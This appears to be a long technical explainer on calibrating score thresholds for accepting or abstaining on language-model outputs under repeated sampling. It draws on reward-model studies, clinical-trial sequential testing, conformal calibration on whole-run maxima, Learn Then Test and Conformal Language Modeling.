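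Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the absolute part of such ratings helps. They trained small reward models on groups of four rated responses. One version learned both the differences within each group and the group's average rating, and another learned only the differences. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without averages ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the top 30% of responses it selected across all prompts had an average rating 0.12 points lower. A benchmark that tests only rankings within a prompt can therefore give a higher score to the model that works worse with a threshold.

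Users' reactions are another source. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to classify the messages that chatbot users sent after each response, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000, 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After leaving out unclear cases and searching for implicit praise, they had 186,000 labelled responses. Some complaints were unjustified, because users also object when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Correcting just 572 such labels raised the smaller reward model's accuracy on test cases where refusal was right from 29% to 90%.

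Peng and colleagues wanted scores that would allow a single threshold for all prompts. On 948 responses to different prompts, their model separated positive from negative feedback much better than models trained on pairs. However, the test labels came from much the same process as the training labels, which favours their model. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it, the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, no better than those selected by ordinary reward models. Peng and colleagues also report a calibration error of only 2.8%, but this applies to the model's confidence about which of two responses is better.

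*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. Training on pairs of outputs makes the preferred one likely to get the higher rating. Extra labels then tie bad outputs to ratings of 1–3, normal ones to 4–6 and good ones to 7–9. These labels cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. They also moved the scores of 100 clearly good responses towards 7–9 and those of 100 clearly bad ones towards 1–3. That second test didn't include borderline outputs, where the position of a threshold matters most.

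An absolute score from a language model isn't necessarily useful. *QUEST* (2026), a system for writing research reports, used a judge model to mark each criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied. About half the scores came out close to the maximum, so *QUEST* switched to comparisons with a reference report. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extracts narrower yes/no questions from human feedback, such as whether the information is accurate. The answers are absolute, but someone must still decide which criteria an acceptable output has to meet.

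For tasks with right and wrong answers, a verifier can learn from whether each answer is correct. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a verifier that rates answers from 0 to 10. Training converts a rating v into a probability p = 0.1 + 0.08v, then rewards the verifier with log p if the answer is correct and log(1 − p) if it is wrong. The expected reward is highest when p matches the true chance of being correct, so a rating of 5 should mean 50% and a rating of 9 should mean 82%. But p can't exceed 90%, so the verifier should give a 10 to every answer that is at least 90% likely to be correct. A threshold on these ratings therefore can't separate answers that are 90% reliable from those that are 99.9% reliable.

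The share of tests passed has a fixed zero and maximum and needs no human labels once the tests exist, but it isn't the probability that a program is correct. Some wrong programs got a perfect score in Cho and Sun's study, and the same score is weaker evidence of correctness on an exercise whose tests miss the likely mistakes.

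## How do thresholds that rise with the number of samples work?

A threshold of zero may be strict enough for one candidate, but sampling 32 candidates for a hard prompt gives the reward model 32 chances to overrate a bad one. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as the number of candidates grows. They call their method best of mini-N in-loop.

### Sampling in batches

The system divides its budget of N candidates into L batches of n candidates each. Every batch has its own threshold, which the designer calculates in advance. A run then goes as follows:

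1. The model writes a batch of n candidates, and the reward model scores them.
2. The system finds the highest score among all the candidates so far, including those from earlier batches.
3. It compares this score with the threshold for the number of candidates drawn so far. If the score is higher, the system returns that candidate and stops.
4. Otherwise the model writes the next batch. If no batches remain, the system abstains.

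Rho and Lee also let a designer return the best candidate after the last batch even though it failed the threshold, but doing so gives up the protection against false acceptances. A faster version of the method keeps the threshold at zero throughout.

In the main test, the system drew two batches of 16 candidates, with a threshold of 0.599 after the first and 0.748 after the second. Suppose the best candidate in the first batch scores 0.55. The system draws the second batch, where the best candidate scores 0.65. This is below 0.748, so the system abstains. It would have returned the same candidate if it had appeared in the first batch. The threshold rises because a bad candidate is more likely to reach 0.65 by luck among 32 candidates than among 16.

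### Setting the thresholds

To calibrate the thresholds, Rho and Lee use the reward model's scores for candidates on hard prompts, where the model almost never writes anything acceptable. To find these prompts, they start with 500 prompts and have the model write 150 candidates for each. For every prompt, they count the candidates that score above zero, which they treat as acceptable, and run a binomial test. The null hypothesis is that more than 5% of the model's candidates for the prompt are acceptable. The p-value is the chance of a count this low if the true share were 5%. If it is below 1%, they classify the prompt as hard.

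If the true share is 5%, an average of 7.5 of the 150 candidates will score above zero. A count of zero has a p-value of 0.05%, a count of one 0.4%, and a count of two 1.8%. A prompt therefore counts as hard only if at most one candidate scores above zero.

Rho and Lee then pool all the scores from the hard prompts. Let F(r) be the share of these scores that are no higher than r. A single candidate for a hard prompt then has a 1 − F(0) chance of passing a threshold of zero, and they want the best of N candidates to have the same chance of passing its threshold. If the candidates are independent draws from the pool, all N of them score at most r with probability F(r)^N. The threshold τ_N therefore has to satisfy

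F(τ_N)^N = F(0).

For example, if F(0) is 95%, a single candidate has a 5% chance of passing a threshold of zero, but the chance that at least one of 32 candidates passes is 81%. Solving the equation for N = 32 gives F(τ_32) = 0.95^(1/32), or 99.84%. Only 0.16% of candidates for hard prompts score above τ_32, so the best of 32 exceeds it 5% of the time.

This 5% is the rate at which single candidates for hard prompts score above zero, and nobody chose it as a tolerable risk. A designer who wants a limit of 1% can put 0.99 on the right-hand side of the equation instead.

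Rho and Lee don't report F(0), but it must be at least 99.3%, because at most one in 150 candidates for a hard prompt scores above zero in their test. The rate they hold constant is therefore at most 0.7%. The next table shows their thresholds and how rare higher scores must be in the pool. The last column gives the chance that a labeller would accept an output scoring exactly at each threshold if it were the only one on offer.

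| Candidates so far | Threshold | Hard-prompt candidates that score higher | Chance that a labeller accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.260 | at most 1 in 600 | 56% |
| 8 | 0.380 | at most 1 in 1,200 | 59% |
| 12 | 0.517 | at most 1 in 1,800 | 63% |
| 16 | 0.599 | at most 1 in 2,400 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.659 | at most 1 in 3,000 | 66% |
| 24 | 0.698 | at most 1 in 3,600 | 67% |
| 28 | 0.727 | at most 1 in 4,200 | 67% |
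| 32 | 0.748 | at most 1 in 4,800 | 68% |

The simulated labellers would reject an output at the highest threshold about a third of the time. This threshold is still demanding, because they would reject even a perfect output 27% of the time.

The highest thresholds depend on very few scores. If all 500 prompts had been hard, the pool would have held 75,000 scores, of which at most about 16 could exceed 0.748. With only 50 hard prompts, that limit would have been one or two. A second calibration with new samples might therefore produce a noticeably different threshold.

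The method also needs a finely graded score. About one in seven of Cho and Sun's stored wrong programs got a perfect score, so any threshold on the share of tests passed that accepts at most 0.16% of them would have to reject every program.

The thresholds in the table are specific to one reward model. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) shows how much thresholds can vary between models. In its system for deciding when to offer a user a hint, the threshold that kept false alarms at 2% differed more than threefold among six candidate models. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered a model's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, by 28 points out of 100.

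### The risk over several looks

Each threshold keeps the chance of acceptance at 1 − F(0) for a system that checks only once, after N candidates. But a run with L batches can check up to L times. Rho and Lee don't calculate the chance that such a run ever accepts a candidate, though it follows from their formula.

Because the thresholds rise, a candidate that fails at one look can't pass at a later one. Only the n newest candidates can pass at each look, even though the system compares the best score so far. At look number l, the system has drawn nl candidates, and each new one stays at or below the threshold with probability F(0)^(1/(nl)). All n of them do so with probability F(0)^(1/l). Multiplying these probabilities over all L looks gives the chance that the run accepts nothing, so the chance that it accepts something is

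1 − F(0)^(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L).

The batch size n cancels out, so only the number of looks matters. The next table gives the results for F(0) = 95% and for 99.3%, the lowest value that the binomial test allows.

| Thresholds and looks | Acceptance on hard prompts, F(0) = 95% | Acceptance on hard prompts, F(0) = 99.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Rising, 1 look | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Rising, 2 looks | 7.4% | 1.0% |
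| Rising, 4 looks | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| Rising, 8 looks | 13.0% | 1.8% |
| Rising, 32 looks | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| Fixed at zero, 32 candidates | 81% | 19% |

The rising thresholds remove most of the extra risk from sampling 32 candidates, but they don't hold the risk at the intended level. With eight looks, the risk is more than two and a half times that level. These figures are upper limits on the false acceptance rate for hard prompts, since an accepted output may occasionally be acceptable.

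The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so a system without a budget would eventually accept something on every hard prompt. But the sum grows so slowly that, at F(0) = 95%, it would take more than 400,000 looks for the chance of acceptance to reach 50%. In practice, the excess risk comes mostly from the first few looks.

### The same problem in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have dealt with repeated testing for decades. Researchers running a trial of a new treatment want to check the results as they come in over months or years, so that they can stop early if the treatment clearly works. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's two-page note, which showed doctors that testing the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive to nearly 20%. Testing at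 the 1.07% level each time brings it back to 5%.

The increase depends on how much data the looks share. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time, but the chance is lower in trials because each test reuses the earlier patients' data. For ten looks with Rho and Lee's thresholds, the chance is about 14%, since a candidate that fails once cannot be accepted later. To keep the total at 5%, each of the ten thresholds would have to allow a 1.7% chance of acceptance instead of 5%.

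In another example, from AI monitoring, Sadhuka and colleagues compared their monitor with simpler ones, including one that stops an agent at the first step where the verifier's score falls below a fixed level. That simpler monitor sometimes flagged more good runs than the user had allowed. Repeated checks may not be the only cause, because even with a single check, the fixed level would be correct only if the verifier's scores were accurate probabilities.

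In a clinical trial with several looks at the data, each look has its own threshold. If the treatment has no effect, the chance that the result crosses the threshold at one or more looks must equal the chosen error rate, α (Stallard, Todd and colleagues, 2020, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*). Many sets of thresholds meet this condition, because it is one equation with several unknowns. Statisticians have proposed different sets, depending on how willing they are to stop a trial early.

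*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares three interim analysis methods for a trial with five evenly spaced looks and a total error of 5%. Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. Peto's requires a p-value below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last. O'Brien and Fleming's threshold starts very strict and relaxes to about 0.04 by the last look.

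These methods require researchers to fix the number of looks before the trial begins, but patients may join more slowly than expected, or the monitoring committee may want to check more often. Lan and DeMets (1983) removed this requirement in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*. Researchers choose a function that sets how much of the total error rate, α, the trial may have used by the time it has collected a given share of its data. The threshold at each look depends on that function and on the looks so far, but not on how many more will follow.

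Lan and DeMets give three such functions. With α at 5%, the first, which resembles O'Brien and Fleming's method, uses less than 0.6 percentage points of α in the first half of the trial. In the same period, a function that uses α evenly uses 2.5 points, and one that resembles Pocock's method uses 3.1. With five looks, the first function requires a result more than four standard deviations above zero at the first look, but only 1.74 at the last.

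A stroke trial in Brazil used such a plan to compare standard care with and without a procedure that removes the blood clot. The researchers planned to analyse results after 25%, 50% and 75% of the 690 patients had completed their follow-up. Ciolino and colleagues report that they could stop at the first analysis if the p-value was below 0.0125. It was 0.004 after 174 patients, and the researchers stopped enrolling.

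The FDA's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) applies the same principle. It asks researchers who want the option of stopping a trial early to plan thresholds that control the overall chance of a false positive. It also warns that trials that stop early tend to overestimate the benefit, because they stop when the data happen to be extreme. Similarly, when a candidate passes a high threshold, part of its score is usually luck, so its true quality tends to be lower than the reward model's score suggests.

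### Two ways to keep the risk at the intended level

The simplest fix is to calculate the threshold for the full budget and use it at every check. With a budget of 32, the system would compare every batch with τ_32, which was 0.748 in Rho and Lee's experiment. It would then accept a candidate only if at least one of the 32 scored above τ_32, which by construction happens with probability 1 − F(0). This probability stays the same however often the system checks, even if it checks after every candidate. However, the first batch has to pass the strictest threshold, so the system stops early less often.

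The other repair is to divide the error budget among the looks, as trial statisticians do. The designer gives each batch a share w of the budget, with all the shares adding up to one, and chooses the batch's threshold t to satisfy

F(t)^n = F(0)^w.

If the system considers only the new candidates at each look, it accepts nothing with probability F(0) raised to the sum of the shares, which is F(0) because the shares sum to 1. Rho and Lee's thresholds give the batches shares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first batch alone uses the whole budget, so each later batch pushes the total further over it. Dividing each share by the sum of all the shares brings the total back to 1, and the thresholds still rise. With two batches, the shares become two thirds and one third.

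The next table compares the options for two batches of 16 candidates when F(0) is 95%.

| Thresholds | Accepted by the first look | Accepted by the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Zero at both looks | 56% | 81% |
| τ_16, then τ_32 (Rho and Lee) | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| τ_32 at both looks | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Rising, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3 | 3.4% | 5.0% |

Using τ_32 throughout amounts to spreading the false-acceptance budget evenly over the run. Rising thresholds allocate more of it to early samples, which makes it easier to stop after the first batch but harder to accept anything from the second. This fits the earlier finding that outputs accepted late in a run are more often wrong.

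Thresholds that fall over time, like O'Brien and Fleming's, make less sense here. Trial statisticians are strict at first because an early result rests on few patients and can easily change. A candidate's score is as reliable in the first batch as in the last. Falling thresholds would also let rejected candidates pass later, because the system compares the best score so far with each new threshold. The chance of acceptance over the whole run would then depend only on the final, lowest threshold. That threshold would have to be at least τ_N, so the stricter ones before it would delay acceptance without lowering the risk of a false acceptance.

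Designers can also divide the budget without limiting the number of batches, by giving batch l a share of 1/(l(l + 1)). These shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on) never add up to more than one, so at F(0) = 95% the total risk on a hard prompt stays below 5% however long the run continues. But the thresholds quickly become so high that no score in the calibration pool exceeds them.

When candidates are independent and F is known, the system can choose the size of each batch after seeing earlier scores, as long as it fixes the new batch's share before drawing it and the shares never add up to more than one. Trials with a spending function don't allow this freedom. Stallard and colleagues note that the timing of looks in such a trial must not depend on the results. If researchers add a look because a result has just missed its threshold, the next result is likely to be close to the threshold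 too. With independent candidates and a known F, a near miss doesn't help predict the next batch's scores. This no longer holds if the model sees its earlier attempts and revises them.

Both repairs depend on F being correct. Trial statisticians can usually derive their thresholds from theory because they assume that the results at successive looks follow a multivariate normal distribution with known correlations, as *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains. No comparable theory describes how a reward model scores bad outputs, so F has to be estimated from data.

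### The guardrail experiment

Rho and Lee tested their thresholds on the film-review task. They generated the continuations with Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model that they had trained further on 10,000 positive reviews from the film site IMDB. Each prompt was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They trained the reward model on 10,000 choices by the simulated labellers, who could pick one of two continuations or reject both.

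The experiment compared best-of-32 with a threshold of zero against two batches of 16 with thresholds of 0.599 and 0.748. For each prompt, it was recorded whether the selected output was acceptable and whether it passed the threshold.

| Measure | Best-of-32, threshold zero | Two batches of 16, rising thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 210 | 63 |
| Error among accepted outputs | 12.0% | about 5.6% |
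| Unacceptable selections that passed | 54.1% | 15.8% |
| Acceptable selections that passed (recall) | 95.4% | 65.7% |
| Average true rating, from −1 to 1 | 0.486 | 0.466 |

False acceptances fell by 70%, and the error rate among accepted outputs roughly halved. The error rate fell less because the system also accepted far fewer outputs. It returned something in about 56% of cases, compared with about 87% for best-of-32. For every false acceptance it avoided, it rejected roughly three additional acceptable outputs. This may be worthwhile if a person can take over, but not if the user is left with no answer.

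Rho and Lee describe the drop in the average rating from 0.486 to 0.466 as negligible. But this average probably includes outputs that the system refused to return, since stricter thresholds should raise an average of only accepted outputs. It therefore doesn't measure the loss from the additional refusals.

The counts add up to 2,000 selections per method, which doesn't fit the reported 1,000 prompts. This doesn't affect the percentages in the table, but it does affect the false acceptance rate per run. With 2,000 runs, the rate fell from 10.5% to about 3%. With 1,000, it would have fallen from 21% to about 6%.

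The experiment also doesn't show how much the batches contributed, because the comparison changes both the batching and the thresholds. It didn't include best-of-32 with a threshold of 0.748. If both methods drew the same 32 candidates, the two-batch method would accept something in every run where best-of-32 with that threshold did, because any candidate above 0.748 passes at either look unless the system has already stopped. The two-batch method would also accept in some runs where the best score in the first batch was between 0.599 and 0.748. Splitting the budget can therefore only add acceptances, so the reduction in errors must come from the higher thresholds. The reported results support this, since two batches with a threshold of zero at both looks produced 225 false acceptances, slightly more than best-of-32.

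A useful comparison would count both methods' errors at the same recall. Raising the threshold on almost any informative score reduces false acceptances and loses some good outputs, so the experiment shows that the reward model's scores above zero carry information, but not that these thresholds are better than a single higher one. It also doesn't test whether the acceptance rate on hard prompts stayed at 1 − F(0), because the counts combine easy and hard prompts.

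### Prompts that the calibration leaves out

The thresholds are meant for hard prompts, on which the model almost never produces an acceptable output. But the calibration identifies these prompts using the reward model's scores. If the reward model often gives high scores to bad outputs for a prompt, many of the 150 candidates score above zero, and the prompt doesn't count as hard. The calibration therefore leaves out the prompts most likely to cause false acceptances.

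If the model can't write an acceptable output for a prompt, the chance that the binomial test classifies the prompt as hard depends on how often the reward model is wrong about those outputs.

| Bad candidates that score above zero | Chance that the prompt counts as hard |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 83% |
| 1% | 56% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.4% |

A prompt in the last row almost never enters the calibration pool. If 2% of its bad candidates also score above 0.748, the best of 32 exceeds that threshold 48% of the time. The calibration would still give a rate below 1%, because its selection rule allows no higher rate.

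This also makes F(0) a poor measure of the reward model's accuracy. Rho and Lee choose prompts for which at most one of 150 scores is above zero, then measure how rarely those prompts produce scores above zero. With a less accurate reward model, they would exclude more prompts, but F(0) for the rest would still be at least 99.3%.

Using the same 150 scores to select the prompts and to estimate F adds a further bias. If 2% of a prompt's candidates score above zero, three of 150 should do so on average. The prompt counts as hard only if one or none happens to do so, so it enters the pool only with an unusually low count. Drawing new candidates after the selection would remove this bias, but not the circularity.

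Removing the circularity requires using the true standard to identify hard prompts. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the sentiment classifier could have been used for this, since it already supplied the ratings. With human labellers, checking 150 outputs for each of 500 prompts would take 75,000 judgements. Checking only the candidates that score above zero would take far fewer, and no others can become false acceptances at these thresholds. A prompt whose high-scoring candidates were bad would then stay in the calibration pool.

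## Can one threshold be calibrated for a whole run of samples?

Rho and Lee start from the scores of single candidates and assume that candidates are independent when they go from one candidate to 32. A designer can avoid that assumption by treating each run as a single observation and using only the highest score that an unacceptable candidate reached in that run.

### Exchangeability and split conformal calibration

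Calibrating on whole runs still requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the prompts carries no information. Suppose someone draws 100 prompts at random from a chatbot's logs, uses 99 for calibration and treats the last as new. Each of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one. Prompts drawn independently from the same source are always exchangeable, but independence isn't necessary, since cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next. Exchangeability fails if the new prompt comes from a different source, such as next year's users.

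Suppose every prompt gets a number, calculated the same way. If there are n calibration prompts and no ties, the new prompt's number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that it is among the j largest is therefore j/(n + 1), whatever distribution the numbers follow.

Split conformal calibration turns this fact into a threshold, using a calibration set kept apart from training. To keep the chance that a new number exceeds the threshold at or below α, the developer sorts the n calibration numbers and takes the k-th smallest, where

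k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) explains that this method usually produces sets of labels. For example, an image classifier can give each possible label a number for how badly it fits a photo. The set includes every label whose number is at or below the threshold, perhaps "cat" and "lynx". It contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. A system that returns a single output needs a different number.

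### The whole-run threshold

The calibration goes as follows:

1. For each calibration prompt, the model uses its full budget of N candidates, however well the early ones score.
2. People, or a full set of tests, check the candidates against the true standard.
3. The designer records M, the highest score among the unacceptable candidates. If every candidate was acceptable, M is minus infinity.
4. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest of these n maxima.

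The system may then return a candidate only if its score is above τ.

To see why this works, imagine that the run on the new prompt also continued to its full budget, and call its highest unacceptable score M_new. If the system returns an unacceptable candidate, that candidate is one of the N and scores above τ, so M_new must be above τ as well. Therefore

P(false acceptance) ≤ P(M_new > τ) ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

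The second step is the rank argument, and ties can only lower the probability. The proof does not restrict when the system stops or which passing candidate it returns. The system can take the first one, wait for the best one, or check after every candidate. The proof requires only that the runs be exchangeable, so candidates within a run can depend on each other, for example because the model revises its earlier attempts.

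With 99 calibration prompts and α = 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The threshold is the 95th smallest maximum, so at most four of the 99 runs contain an unacceptable candidate that scores above it. The new run's maximum exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five largest of all 100, which has a probability of at most 5%.

The smallest usable calibration set has 19 prompts for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. At those sizes, the threshold is the largest maximum. With fewer prompts, k is larger than n, and the system must always abstain. It must also always abstain if too many calibration runs contain a bad output with the highest possible score. For example, if five of the 99 calibration runs contain a wrong program that passes all the visible tests, τ is a perfect score, and no program can exceed it.

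To determine M, a checker only needs to label candidates from the highest score down to the first unacceptable one. On a hard prompt, this is usually the first candidate checked.

The calibration runs must produce candidates the same way the deployed system does. If the deployed model receives feedback after each rejection, it must receive the same feedback after every candidate during calibration, including those that τ would have accepted. The feedback can't depend on τ. Using a smaller budget after calibration is safe because it can only lower the maximum, but a larger budget requires a new calibration.

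Using the true standard avoids the circularity in Rho and Lee's calibration. Calibrating on whole runs also accounts for how errors cluster. Suppose all candidates are unacceptable, and that 0.01% of them pass some threshold on nine-tenths of the prompts and 20% pass on the rest. Across all prompts, 2% pass. If candidates were independent draws from this pool, 48% of runs with 32 candidates would contain one that passes. Only 10% of runs actually do, because nearly all the candidates that pass come from the same tenth of the prompts. Calibrating on the pool would therefore make the threshold unnecessarily strict.

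The limit applies to the false acceptance rate per run, averaged over all prompts. A designer can instead limit the acceptance rate on tasks the system cannot do by calibrating only on prompts for which all N candidates were unacceptable.

### The cost of allowing any stopping rule

The whole-run maximum counts a run as dangerous even if the system would have returned a good candidate before reaching the bad one. On the easier prompts from the earlier example, where half the candidates are acceptable and 2% of the others pass the check, a system that returns the first candidate to pass makes a false acceptance only about 2% of the time. But 27% of runs with 32 candidates contain an unacceptable candidate that would pass. A threshold based on the maximum protects against all such candidates, including those the system would never have returned.

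A designer who commits to one stopping rule before calibration can record a smaller M for each prompt. If the system returns the first candidate above the threshold, that candidate has the highest score so far, because all the earlier ones were at or below the threshold. The designer can therefore ignore any unacceptable candidate that came after a higher-scoring one. For best-of-N, M is the top-scoring candidate's score if that candidate is unacceptable and minus infinity otherwise, so each prompt needs only one label. The same proof applies in both cases, but the guarantee covers only the chosen stopping rule.

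### How far the true rate can differ from 5%

The 5% limit holds on average over possible calibration sets and prompts. A particular set of 99 prompts may contain unusually few dangerous ones, and the threshold will then be too low. If the prompts are independent draws and no maxima tie, there is a 44% chance that more than 5% of new runs have a maximum above the threshold, and a 2.5% chance that more than 10% do.

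A designer can instead ask for 95% confidence that the true rate is at most ε. Suppose the threshold is low enough that exactly j calibration maxima lie above it. The chance that this threshold is too low is then

P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ j),

where Bin(n, ε) is the number of dangerous runs among n if each is dangerous with probability ε. For j = 0, the threshold is the largest maximum and the formula becomes (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 5%, this first falls below 5% at n = 59. With ε at 1%, it does so at n = 299.

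| Calibration maxima above the threshold | Runs needed for a 5% limit | Runs needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

With 99 prompts and a 5% limit, at most one maximum can lie above the threshold, so the designer has to use the 98th smallest maximum instead of the 95th. This higher threshold makes the system abstain more often.

### Path maxima in other systems

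Several papers from 2026 calibrate on the most extreme value along a whole path, though each limits a different error. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, want to stop a model from reasoning at length about questions that have no answer, such as a mathematics problem with a missing number. Every 250 tokens, their system calculates how often the model has used phrases that express uncertainty, such as "impossible to determine". To calibrate the threshold, the system uses only well-posed questions. It records the highest frequency reached at any check on each question and sets the threshold to the k-th smallest of these maxima. As in E-valuator, this limits the chance of a false alarm, here interrupting the model on a well-posed question, and not the chance of a wrong answer.

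Xie and colleagues also tried a rule that tests at each check and corrects for the number of tests. They acknowledge that the correction assumes the tests are independent, which they are not, and that nobody knows in advance how many checks a run will need. The threshold based on maxima avoids both problems.

Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, limit an error closer to a false acceptance. They work on planning problems such as choosing which power lines to switch on. A solver often finds an excellent solution long before it can prove that no better one exists. In one case, it had the best solution after 57 seconds but ran for almost 120. Clarke and Stellato train a neural network to estimate how far the current solution is from the best one, and stop the solver when the estimate is low enough.

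They set the stopping level using the lowest estimate that the network gave in each calibration run up to the point where the solution became good enough. A new run is then guaranteed, with at least 95% probability, to stop with a solution within 0.1% of the best. The method reduced solving time by more than 60%. They point out that a level calibrated once on whole runs needs no correction for repeated checks, even if a solver checks its progress hundreds of times.

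Their record can end once the solution is good enough, because a solver keeps the best solution it has found. But a language model's next candidate can be worse than its last, so in repeated sampling the record must include the unacceptable candidates that come after the first acceptable one, unless the stopping rule prevents their return.

*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) studies networks with a classifier after each of several layers, so they can answer easy inputs without running every layer. Each classifier produces a set of possible labels, and the network stops when the set is small enough. Calibrating each layer separately to an error limit does not keep the whole network within the same limit. Suppose each of ten layers gives a single wrong label on a different 2% of inputs and a larger set containing the correct label on the rest. Every layer meets a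 2% error limit, but a network that stops at the first single label is wrong on 20% of inputs.

Habib and Shihab instead measure how badly the true label fits at each layer, keep the worst score for each example, and calibrate one threshold on these maxima. On text classification with a 90% target, the returned sets contained the true label 90% of the time, compared with 81% when each layer had its own threshold. Splitting the error evenly among the layers was also safe but needs far more data. With 100 calibration images and at least 12 layers, it returned all 100 possible labels every time, while the method based on maxima returned about three, even with 24 layers. The latter method guarantees how often the set contains the true label, but the set can also contain wrong labels.

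### Learn Then Test

Many systems have several settings to calibrate, and a designer may want to choose them together, such as a threshold, a budget and a filter for duplicates. Making a setting stricter can also sometimes raise the error rate. For example, if a system returns the first candidate that passes, a higher threshold can make it reject a good candidate and later accept a bad one with a higher score.

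*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) covers these cases by testing complete settings, which the designer lists in advance. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its error rate is above a limit ε. The designer measures the errors on the calibration set and calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the rate were exactly ε. For errors that either happen or don't, the binomial formula above gives the p-value. With one false acceptance in 99 runs and a limit of 5%, it is 3.9%.

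Testing many settings brings back the problem of repeated chances, because an unsafe setting may pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted risk δ by the number of settings. With 20 settings and δ at 5%, each setting needs a p-value of at most 0.25%, which takes 117 runs without an error instead of the 59 needed for a single setting.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this drawback. The designer orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to most lenient, and tests each at the full level δ until one fails. An unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Any order is valid, but a poor one may end the testing early.

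With probability at least 1 − δ, all the settings that pass are safe. The designer can therefore choose any of them, even by comparing their performance on the same data. If none pass, the method returns no setting.

This approach can also limit the error among accepted outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply their method to classifiers that answer only when they are confident. For a fixed setting and independent prompts, the designer can count only the runs that returned an output. If 59 returned outputs are all acceptable, the designer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of returned outputs are unacceptable. A system that abstains half the time needs about 118 runs to return 59 outputs. As with the smaller records above, this guarantee holds only for the stopping rule the designer tested.

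### Conformal Language Modeling

Quach and colleagues used Learn Then Test to decide when a language model has produced enough outputs, but their system returns a set of outputs instead of one. It has three thresholds:

- λ1 is the greatest similarity that a new output may have to those already in the set.
- λ2 is the lowest quality that an individual output may have.
- λ3 is the confidence in the whole set at which sampling stops.

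The system starts with an empty set and samples an output. It discards the output if its quality is below λ2 or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise it adds the output and calculates a confidence score for the set. The system returns the set if this score is at least λ3, and otherwise samples again, up to 20 samples in total.

Each output's quality score was the probability that the model assigned to it, adjusted for length. For the set's confidence score, the researchers compared the number of outputs, the highest quality score and the sum of the quality scores. The choice affects efficiency but not whether the guarantee holds.

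If every output had a 30% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, seven samples would contain at least one acceptable output 92% of the time. But the chance varies between prompts and the system doesn't know it, so the stopping rule's thresholds have to be set from data.

Calibration counts a failure when the returned set contains no acceptable output. One part of the data serves to find efficient combinations of the three thresholds and to order them from the most to the least likely to meet the limit. Fixed-sequence testing on another part then determines which combinations pass. From these, the method picks the one with the best balance between small sets and few unnecessary samples. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data,

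P(the set contains at least one acceptable output) ≥ 1 − ε.

Quach and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, using models of the time such as LLaMA-13B. They repeated each experiment 100 times with different splits of the data and δ set to 5%. The average failure rate was close to the limit but never above it. On trivia questions, stopping rules based on quality scores produced sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted outputs. For the longer texts, the counting rule produced sets of competitive size, but the rule based on the highest quality score generally wasted fewer samples.

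The number of samples allowed per prompt restricts which failure-rate limits can be met. If 20 samples contain no acceptable output for 15% of prompts, no choice of thresholds can bring the failure rate below 15%.

### Why a good set doesn't make a good answer

The guarantee for a set doesn't limit false acceptances. A set of five outputs with one acceptable member counts as a success, but a user who picks one at random gets an unacceptable output 80% of the time. If all sets have five outputs and 90% of them contain an acceptable one, the guarantee ensures only that a random pick is acceptable at least 18% of the time. Adding an output can only help a set contain something acceptable, but it gives a single-output system another chance to return something bad.

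In one of the X-ray examples, the settings required only 30% of sets to contain an acceptable report. The system stopped after three reports, and the first two were wrong. The third counted as acceptable even though, as the researchers note, it placed scarring in the wrong lung, because their automatic check compared 14 findings but didn't distinguish left from right. A doctor who received this set would still have had to work out which report to trust.

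Quach and colleagues provide a second guarantee that resembles a limit on false acceptances. Their system highlights sentences whose confidence score is high enough, and calibration limits the chance that any highlighted sentence is wrong. They calibrate on the sentences in all 20 samples so that the limit holds wherever sampling stops. The reasoning is the same as for the whole-run maximum, but applied to sentences instead of complete outputs.

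### Admitting that some questions are out of reach

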